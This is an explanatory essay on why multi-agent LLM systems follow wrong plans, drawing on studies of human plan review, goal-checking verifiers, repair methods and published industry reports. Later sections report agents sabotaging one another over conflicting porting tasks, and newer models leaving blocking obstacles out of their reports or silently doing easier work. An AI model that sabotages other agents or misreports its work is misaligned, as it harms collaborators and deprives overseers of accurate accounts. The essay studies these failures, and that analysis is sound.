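In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, each with a plan written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the plans were flawed and three were correct. Only some participants could edit the plans, but all of them said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

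People who could not edit the plans trusted them almost regardless of quality. Averaged over the tasks, they trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones.

This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the researchers counted a plan as flawed if any detail was wrong. The plan for paying the credit card bill counted as flawed, but it still led to the right result in 72% to 78% of runs when left unedited. The clearest case of reviewers missing a serious flaw is a currency task that asked for two transactions. The plan put both in one step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan failed every time. Even so, only 11% to 20% of the people who could not edit the plan distrusted it, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it ended up with the right result.

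Editing also damaged plans that were already right. The following averages come from the paper's results for each task, where "supervised" means that people could also correct each action as it happened:

| | Correct results, unedited plans | Correct results, editable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans, automatic execution | 41% | 37% |
| Flawed plans, supervised execution | 38% | 47% |
| Correct plans, automatic execution | 66% | 57% |
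| Correct plans, supervised execution | 68% | 65% |

With supervised execution, editing raised the average success rate by about nine points on flawed plans and lowered it by about three on correct ones. At those rates, editing would help overall only if more than about a quarter of plans were flawed. This threshold is rough because it rests on six tasks, and only two of the differences for individual tasks were statistically significant. With automatic execution, editing lowered the average success rate for both kinds of plan.

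A current model would write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, but reviewing them wouldn't necessarily be easier because the remaining errors may be less obvious. He et al. think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### Making an omission easier to see

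Some errors are harder to spot in a plan than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks, uses four kinds of planted error: a missing step, a needless step, an incorrect step and steps in the wrong order. A reader can often find a needless or misplaced step by reading the plan closely. To find a missing one, like the certificate check, they have to match each requirement in the request to a step in the plan.

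An interface could help with this check by listing the requirements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an ordinary list of steps, then tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The added confidence could be harmful if it makes people approve plans more quickly. In the helmet example, the display would also need to take its requirements from the buyer's own words, not the orchestrator's summary.

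People catch silent errors some of the time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on tasks where its output contained a defect that raised no error, such as wrong handling of refunds in a bill. They resolved 27.8% of these tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The percentages are consistent with 10 of 36 tasks and 18 of 35, which are too few to be certain about the size of the improvement. The participants were also checking finished work, so they had concrete figures to examine, which a plan does not yet contain.

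Reviewing a plan before the run avoids a problem with watching an agent work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports five trials in which people overlooked an error because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself later.

People with expert knowledge may notice errors that agents miss. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several specialist agents on three experiments. The lead agent introduced the most errors, though it caught many of its own. The person's corrections of errors introduced by others made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, compared with 18%, 25% and 22% for the lead agent. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often found problems that required scientific judgement, such as results that made no physical sense. Similarly,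 a buyer who knows building sites might ask about certificates when checking the helmet plan, even without rereading the request.

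## Checking the goal during and after a run

If a buyer approved the helmet plan without noticing the missing standard, a later check could still catch the omission. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks before, during and after a run. A check during the run can handle a plan that changes as work proceeds, but it can't cover steps the system hasn't generated yet. A check afterwards can use the whole trace, but it comes too late to prevent harm.

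### Comparing the work with the plan or with the request

The verifier in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) tests each result on four criteria. One is whether the result meets the objective of the plan step that produced it. "Supplier D charges €9.40" meets the objective "find the unit price from supplier D", and the other ten prices pass in the same way. A verifier with only that criterion inherits the orchestrator's mistake, because the orchestrator wrote the objectives. A more capable model in the same position would also be right to approve all eleven. (The verifier in that paper has a better chance, since another criterion compares each tool call with the user's original intent.)

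In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the verifier receives the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports. Its prompt requires it to list every requirement as answered or missing before it checks any facts. For the helmets, that list would include EN 397, which nothing in the workers' reports would answer. Similarly, the agent in *PIVOT* (2026) re-reads the question just before the final answer and marks each requirement as satisfied or not.

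Such a verifier can reject supplier D without seeing any certificates, because it can tell that nobody has checked them. To find supplier G, the system has to fetch the certificates, so the rejection must lead to a new plan rather than a retry. *VReAct* (2026) makes that easier by giving each level of the specification its own verifier. The system can then tell from a rejection which level failed, and it redoes only that level.

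### What each check is worth

The invented system from the first section gets 62 of 100 runs right, fails 30 by plan and fails 8 by execution. Suppose a developer can add one of two checks, and each wrongly rejects 5% of right results. The plan check catches 90% of execution errors and no plan errors. The goal check catches 60% of errors of either kind. The share of accepted results that are right is then

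$$\text{plan check: } \frac{0.95 \times 62}{0.95 \times 62 + 30 + 0.1 \times 8} = \frac{58.9}{89.7} \approx 66\%$$

$$\text{goal check: } \frac{0.95 \times 62}{0.95 \times 62 + 0.4 \times 38} = \frac{58.9}{74.1} \approx 79\%$$

| Per 100 runs | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | 58.9 | 30.8 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Goal check | 58.9 | 15.2 | 22.8 | 3.1 |

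The plan check works very well, but it raises the system's success rate only from 62% to 66%. A perfect plan check would raise it to 67%. If false alarms are equal, the goal check helps more than the plan check once it catches more than 19% of all errors. Using both would give a success rate of about 82% if their mistakes are independent.

Assuming that both checks raise false alarms equally often may favor the goal check, because it is harder to judge whether a result answers a request than whether a number is a unit price. If the goal check rejected 20% of right results, 77% of accepted results would still be right, but the system would discard 12 right results in every 100 runs.

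### A goal check in a working system

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested a goal check on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and then editing a slide deck. Their harness can divide a task into subtasks, and it can compare the finished product with the original request and repair any defects. They ran the tasks with each feature on and off, using the model GLM-5.2 throughout:

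| What the harness does | Mean score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 |
| Divides the task | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 |
| Checks and repairs | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 |

Checking seems to raise scores as much as dividing the task does, and it takes far less time. But in the version that only checks, 3.9% of tasks went to repair, or about four of the 104. Those four repairs could explain the whole gain only if each added about 0.87 to its task's score. That is possible, because the number of tasks scoring zero fell from nine to two, but I expect some of the gain came from chance differences between runs.

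The check was also lenient. In the full system, 95 products passed the check at the first attempt and nine went to repair, six of which recovered. Only 58 tasks earned full marks, so at least 37 of the 95 fell short somewhere. Part of this is excusable, since some of the benchmark's tasks depend on rules the agent has to infer from the materials.

Zheng and colleagues' worked example is a repair of a failed step. A subtask that should have edited a slide deck crashed, and the verifier detected that the deck was missing. They don't report how many of the nine repairs involved a wrong plan.

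Model judges can be much more accurate when they are given the answer. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tasks, judges with reference solutions or written rubrics agreed with the final assessments in 92% to 100% of checks. A running system has no reference solution, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the accuracy of a goal check than to an estimate of it.

### The repairs to ChatDev and AG2

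Cemri and colleagues tried repairs on two of the frameworks whose failures they had labelled. ChatDev, a simulated software company, originally succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). With better role prompts, which let only a superior agent end a discussion and told the reviewer to look for edge cases, it succeeded on 11 (34.4%). The second repair turned a one-way workflow into a loop that ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the work satisfied all reviews, or when the loop reached a limit on rounds. That version succeeded on 13 tasks (40.6%).

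The paper's main text credits this last gain of 15.6 points to an added step that verifies the high-level task objective, but the appendix describes the changed workflow, which is not equivalent to that step. A loop gives the agents more rounds of revision, which could help even if no agent rechecked the user's request, and a CTO agent that confirms the reviews misses whatever the reviewers overlooked. Isolating the effect of the goal check would require keeping the number of rounds fixed and changing only what the CTO agent compares.

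AG2's results on 200 school maths problems, averaged over six repetitions, depended on the model:

| Version of AG2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of agents | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Prompt with a section on verification | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the gain from the three-agent version was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes were significant (p = 0.03). In both cases, a better prompt did at least as well as a separate verifier. These models are several generations old, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to current systems. The researchers also noticed that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as looking for leftover TODO comments, even when prompted to be thorough. Newer models may do better, but developers can easily test for this.

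### Worker reports that carry evidence

By the time a final check rejects a result, the workers have already spent their effort. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, let workers raise problems earlier. A worker can pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message with three parts:

- **Status:** its progress, and what is uncertain or blocked.
- **Request:** the change it wants.
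- **Evidence:** the tool outputs that support the request.

The orchestrator can then change the worker's subtask, context, tools or step budget, and the same worker carries on with its history intact.

In one run, a worker had to find Greenland's estimated 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. The orchestrator had assigned it a search tool and a page reader, but these kept returning figures for later years. After 26 attempts, the worker reported the problem and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator added a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history, and the worker found the figure with its next call. This change repaired a plan that could not have worked with its original tools, but it came late.

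The method helped most on GAIA2, a benchmark where conditions change while the agent works. With workers running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 55.5% of tasks, compared with 44.5% for a single agent and 43.8% for the best of the other orchestrated systems. It beat the best alternative by only 2.4 points on GAIA and one point on SWE-bench Verified.

Feng and colleagues also removed each part of the message in turn. Success fell every time, and it fell most without the evidence, which they say the orchestrator needs to judge whether a worker's report is reliable. In a separate test, taking away the orchestrator's ability to revise the subtask lowered the score by 10.2 points, compared with 7.8 for context, 7.1 for tools and 6.3 for budgets. GAIA2 deliberately changes the situation after the plan is made, so the 10.2-point drop doesn't measure how many initial plans were wrong.

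The helmet workers would probably have sent no early message. Their prompt would suggest one only for obstacles they couldn't resolve themselves, such as an ambiguous task or a missing tool, and a successful price lookup involves neither. The final report has the same three parts, so its evidence could include the product page showing that D's helmets aren't certified, but a worker with no information about EN 397 has little reason to attach that page.

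Alternatively, the harness can decide when the orchestrator checks on workers. Feng and colleagues compared messages that workers chose to send with fixed check-ins every 5, 10 or 20 steps, and with check-ins only when a worker finished or hit an error. Checking only at those events missed problems that produced no explicit error. Frequent check-ins helped on tasks with changing requirements but interrupted the work and could lower overall success. When the researchers revoked tools at random, workers' own messages led to recovery in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. A missing tool is easy to notice, though, so I expect a much lower recovery rate for a missing requirement.

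### What a self-healing orchestrator repairs

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, match each kind of failure to its own repair instead of always retrying or always replanning:

| What the harness detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| A timeout or an unavailable tool | Retries after a delay, or uses an equivalent tool |
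| Rejected or malformed arguments | Rewrites the call |
| Outdated or insufficient evidence | Searches again, or asks another source |
| Conflicting sources | Cross-checks with an independent source |
| A result that the verifier rejects | Fetches supporting evidence and writes a new answer |
| Repeated actions without progress | Stops, replans from an earlier state, or asks for help |

On 100 synthetic tasks with planted faults, this approach succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for replanning from scratch. The gap widened when each method had only one recovery attempt, with success rates of 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%, respectively. Choosing the right repair therefore matters more when attempts are limited.

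These faults raise an error or leave some other detectable sign. The researchers also planted latent faults, where a tool returned a plausible but wrong result. The self-healing system returned a wrong answer unnoticed in 17.6% of cases without a verifier and in none with one. Suresh Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that this result comes from faults built on known templates. In their smaller test with a live model, the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30.

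None of these experiments tests whether a plan is correct. Every task came with an execution plan that the researchers had confirmed would work if nothing failed, and they then damaged the tools or their outputs. This system would not repair the helmet run unless its verifier compared the answer with the buyer's own words.

### Loops and branches in ordinary code

A developer can also prevent some plan errors by taking decisions away from the orchestrator. *LLM-as-Code* argues that a program should control loops, branches and the order of steps, and should call a model only for work that needs judgement. In its example, an agent summarises eight web pages and writes a report. A model running the process may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits each page exactly once.

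For that kind of error the argument is convincing, and the paper limits it to tasks whose structure is known in advance. It also makes the remaining problem explicit. If a model writes the plan and code carries it out, a wrong or incomplete plan "is executed faithfully". Moving the plan into code that a person wrote helps only with what that person foresaw:

| Error in the helmet plan | With a loop written in advance |
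|---|---|
| Leaves out supplier F | Gone, because the loop covers every supplier on file |
| Compares prices before the last one arrives | Gone, if the programmer put the steps in the right order |
| Leaves out the certificate check | Remains until someone adds the check to the program |
| Ignores a condition in one request, such as delivery by Friday | Remains, because the program has no step for it |
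| Chooses the wrong branch when the program asks a model | Remains |

The third row is still an improvement in one respect, because once a programmer adds the certificate check, every later purchase gets it.

The paper's claim that stronger models can't solve the problem is overstated for practical purposes. A sampled decision is never guaranteed to be correct, but a model that drops one page in a million would be reliable enough for most reports.

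Its evidence comes from an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent scored 86.8% on three parts of the OSWorld benchmark, compared with 80.4% for the best system on the public leaderboard. These scores don't seem comparable, because no single weighting of the three parts reproduces both the agent's overall score and those of its competitors. The leaderboard scores probably cover more of the benchmark. The results for each part are a fairer test. On browser tasks, the code-driven agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.5%, while the same model alone scored 78.5%. On tasks that span several applications, the scores were 80.0% and 60.2%. These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of the rest of the agent's design.

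### People who steer a running system

AGDebugger helps a person supervising a run find an error and correct it. The user can pause a team of agents, read their messages, go back to an earlier one, edit it and run the team again from there. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tried it on two web questions that Magentic-One, a team of agents, consistently got wrong.

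In a study of AGDebugger, six people first looked for the errors in logs of 71 and 90 messages. They spent about ten of their fifteen minutes reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a reduced version that didn't allow edits, so the tool's value was in testing repairs.

Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer, starting with a list of the errors the first group had found. Only two succeeded. Of the 24 edits the eight made, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified one and five changed the plan. Both successful participants edited messages near the start. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told the web surfer to sort a table before reading from it. Later edits often had no obvious effect, perhaps because the models still had all the earlier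 messages in their input. Two people are very weak evidence, but a wrong plan would seem to need an early edit.

Some edits failed because the user didn't know how an agent worked. Several people gave the web surfer a list of things to do, but it could handle only one task per instruction. Without running the same edit several times, users also couldn't tell whether it had worked or the model had just happened to answer differently.

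#### What a supervisor needs to see

A log of the agents' actions is not enough to check whether they met the goal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant believed a log that said the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Of the three types of summary tested, a flowchart of the process helped people find the fewest errors, and a list of requirements and assumptions helped them find the most.

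For the helmets, a good display would put the buyer's sentence beside a list of its requirements, with the tool output that supports each one. It would show no supporting output for EN 397.

#### When to interrupt

Constant monitoring is unrealistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents did little monitoring in real time and put more effort into setting up the task, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that oversight tools, including AGDebugger and WaitGPT (which displays a model's analysis code as it appears), are generally designed for users who have time for deliberate inspection. The waits while an agent works are often too short and unpredictable for that.

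Interrupting an agent can also do damage. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of web agents whose users add, revise or withdraw requirements midway, cites earlier tests in which interruptions made reasoning models much less accurate. A supervisor therefore has reason to interrupt only when it matters most.

One time to check the goal is just before an action that nobody can undo. AGDebugger can return the agents to an earlier state, but it can't unsend an email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that systems prefer drafts, dry runs and other reversible steps, and that designers decide explicitly how much oversight each kind of risky action needs. If the helmet system could place orders, it should stop at a draft order and show the buyer the requirements list.

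### Time, tokens and false alarms

The time and calls a check adds depend on the system around it. The goal check in *OneDayAgent* added about two minutes per task when the harness didn't divide the work, but over 15 minutes when the harness did, for a gain of 1.7 points. In Suresh Babu and Agrawal's test with latent faults, the verifier and the repairs it prompted raised the average number of calls per run from 1.74 to 3.12. When faults produced visible errors, the verifier added one call per run and didn't increase the number of successes.

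Messages between workers and the orchestrator can save more than they cost. In Feng and colleagues' system, they made up 9% of the cost on GAIA2 and an estimated 35% on GAIA. Because workers wasted less effort, total cost was still 40% lower on GAIA2 and 11% lower on GAIA than for a system that replans only after a worker finishes.

False alarms are harder to assess, since few of these papers count them. VeriMAP's tests for programming tasks, at least, rejected correct results far more often than the 5% in the invented example. If a person had to review each alarm in that example and spent ten minutes reading, roughly the time AGDebugger's users needed before their first edit, the goal check would take over four hours per 100 runs and the plan check under two. The goal check's extra time would all go to results that really are wrong, because both checks raise the same three false alarms.

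## Reports from large agent teams in use

Companies that run large agent teams sometimes publish accounts of them, usually covering bigger teams and longer tasks than controlled experiments do. These companies choose what to publish, often sell the model being used, and seldom say how many runs failed. Their accounts are good evidence that a failure or a success can happen, but not of how often it does.

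### A research team with one lead agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the orchestrated team behind the Research feature of its assistant Claude. The lead agent plans a strategy for the user's question and saves it to a separate memory, so it keeps the plan if its input grows too long. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent reads their reports and decides whether to create more subagents, change the strategy or finish.

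Many of the errors Anthropic describes involve delegation. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent told subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025, because the plan hadn't divided the topic between them. Anthropic changed the prompts so that each subagent gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules about scale, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact.

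A plan can also send an agent to the wrong source. If the answer exists only in a company's Slack messages, an agent that searches the web is "doomed from the start", even if every search works.

When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the engineers couldn't tell whether the queries, the sources or the tools were at fault until they recorded full traces. Human testers noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources. A run with this problem can appear free of errors, because each search succeeds and each claim matches its source. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

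A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. This appears to be a relative gain, but Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

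Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. A fairer test of orchestration would give the single agent the same token budget. When Kim, Gu and colleagues did that for web research, the orchestrated system gained 0.2% over the single agent. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that single agents handle most enterprise workflows effectively.

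### Teams that write computer-checked proofs

Some of the largest teams have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2). Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check step by step. Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing them, gave occasional high-level instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

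Several earlier attempts had failed, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. In those attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform whose shared graph links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Any agent could split a statement, so no single orchestrator controlled the plan.

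DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible. Peng belongs to both the lab and Anthropic, so this isn't an independent judgement. A later run succeeded without the platform.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that run. One lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of the newer model Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. Under the prompt, the lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database.

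The 1,000 agents, however, started with 59 intermediate milestones as well as the final theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the 11-day run. The milestones supplied the top level of a plan that was already known to work, so the run is better evidence that a lead agent can coordinate 999 helpers than that it can find the route by itself.

Martin describes hardware failures in the most detail. When 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so the 1,000 agents each got a separate virtual machine. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions. These safety controls wouldn't necessarily stop a plan that is harmless but unproductive.

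Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. People did more to direct this project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and publish the blueprint they gave the agents.

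| | Fermat, 11-day run | Fermat, 1,000-agent run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead, 999 helpers | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | Automatic reminders of the time left | Engineers and mathematicians |

### Why a wrong plan can't produce an accepted wrong proof

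Suppose an agent splits a theorem into lemmas A and B and proves that the theorem follows from them. Lean accepts that argument whether or not A is true. If A is false, the plan is wrong even though the agent carried out its own step correctly. No agent can then prove A, so the theorem stays unproved until somebody changes the plan. The mistake wastes time and tokens, but it can't make Lean accept a proof of something false.

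According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents discovered on day 9 of the 11-day run that one statement was false as written. They corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it less than three hours later.

Agents also tried to catch false statements in the plan before anyone worked on them. On day 11, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. If both had missed the error, agents might have wasted hours on the lemma, but Lean would still have rejected any attempted proof.

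A published proof can also be a wrong plan. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and took another route. A team that followed that argument exactly would have got stuck.

With a reliable check on the goal, a system can afford to try again. The invented system from the first section succeeds in 62% of runs. If a perfect check rejected every wrong result and each new attempt started with an independent plan, the chance of success within three attempts would be

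$$1 - (1-0.62)^3 \approx 0.945.$$

The system would also never return a wrong answer. Real attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Checking each piece separately would not have been enough, even in Lean. Prove2Me checks each statement's proof against the statements it relies on, so two statements that relied on each other could both pass without either being proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, an agent therefore told the project's readers that an independent recheck was still to come. The recheck recompiled the whole proof and looked for circular dependencies. Heng found the same weakness in pairwise checks.

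### What people still have to confirm

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero. It is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The table adds an invented mistake of a more dangerous kind:

| Statement given to Lean | True? | What happens |
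|---|---|---|
| No natural numbers, including zero, satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for $n \geq 3$ | No | No proof can pass |
| No positive whole numbers satisfy it for $n \geq 3$ | Yes | An accepted proof establishes Fermat's Last Theorem |
| No positive whole numbers satisfy it when $n$ is a multiple of 4 | Yes | An accepted proof establishes only an old special case |

The statement with zero at least prevents the agents from finishing, so someone will probably investigate. The statement about multiples of 4 is more like the helmet goal without EN 397, because the checker accepts the result even though part of the goal is missing.

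The goal of the 11-day run was easy to confirm. People wrote it in one line, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked.

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against many errors. For example, if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably omit a real one, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is weaker evidence against errors of that kind.

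Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

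### Software, games and business tasks

Some software projects have a goal that a computer can test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux 6.9 operating-system kernel for three types of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test, but it is weaker than a proof because a compiler that passes it could still mishandle another program.

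Other goals are much harder to test. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Agents running the newer models merged most of the code changes they proposed, though those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding each other's files. The games were still consistently bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were inscrutable, and they were very hard to learn. Making one agent the CEO in the prompt and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference.

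This resembles the helmet run because the individual contributions fitted together but the product still missed the goal. The match isn't exact, because merged changes can contain bugs, and Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which could affect both the plan and the work.

In another experiment in the same report, inspired by behaviour Anthropic had seen in real deployment, three agents each had to move the same program to a different programming language. None of them initially knew about the others. Each instruction was reasonable, but no result could satisfy all three. The agents assumed the others were deliberately impeding them and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The agents had no orchestrator, but if one had assigned these subtasks,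 its plan would have been impossible however well the workers carried it out.

Groups of agents can also overlook decisive facts that their members already have. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts for the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. An orchestrator that asked its workers only for recommendations could make the same mistake as the groups.

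Research reports and business workflows usually have no equivalent of a proof checker. For its research system, Anthropic had a model grade each report on accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The completeness grade helps check whether a report met its goal, but it is the model's judgement rather than a proof. A business task may also depend on a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a buyer needing helmets by Friday, which a grader couldn't find in the request.

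### Obstacles that workers don't report

Without a proof checker, an orchestrator depends heavily on what its workers report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

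We can infer from this finding how an orchestrator might be affected. Suppose the helmet orchestrator has the right plan and asks a worker for supplier G's price and certificate. The certificate file is missing, and the worker reports only the price, €11.20. The orchestrator might conclude that G has no certificate and choose a more expensive supplier. Or it might assume that the worker checked the certificate and found nothing wrong, which would be dangerous if the supplier were D. In both cases, an obstacle the worker could see has become a latent fault for the orchestrator.

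An orchestrator can also keep a wrong plan because a worker doesn't report an obstacle. In Feng and colleagues' system, the worker looking for Greenland's population got better tools only because it reported that the ones it had weren't working. If it had returned the nearest figure it could find without mentioning the problem, the orchestrator would have had no reason to change the plan.

A harness could catch some of these omissions by taking the errors from failed tool calls in the trace and attaching them to the worker's report. This wouldn't help if the worker did an easier version of the task without saying so, because there might be no error to attach.

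Current models also still stop too early. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks ending too early, although OpenAI believes that some of them did not have the last-minute improvements. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also gives advice for turns that end before the work is done. An orchestrator that mistakes an early stop for a finished subtask could combine incomplete results.
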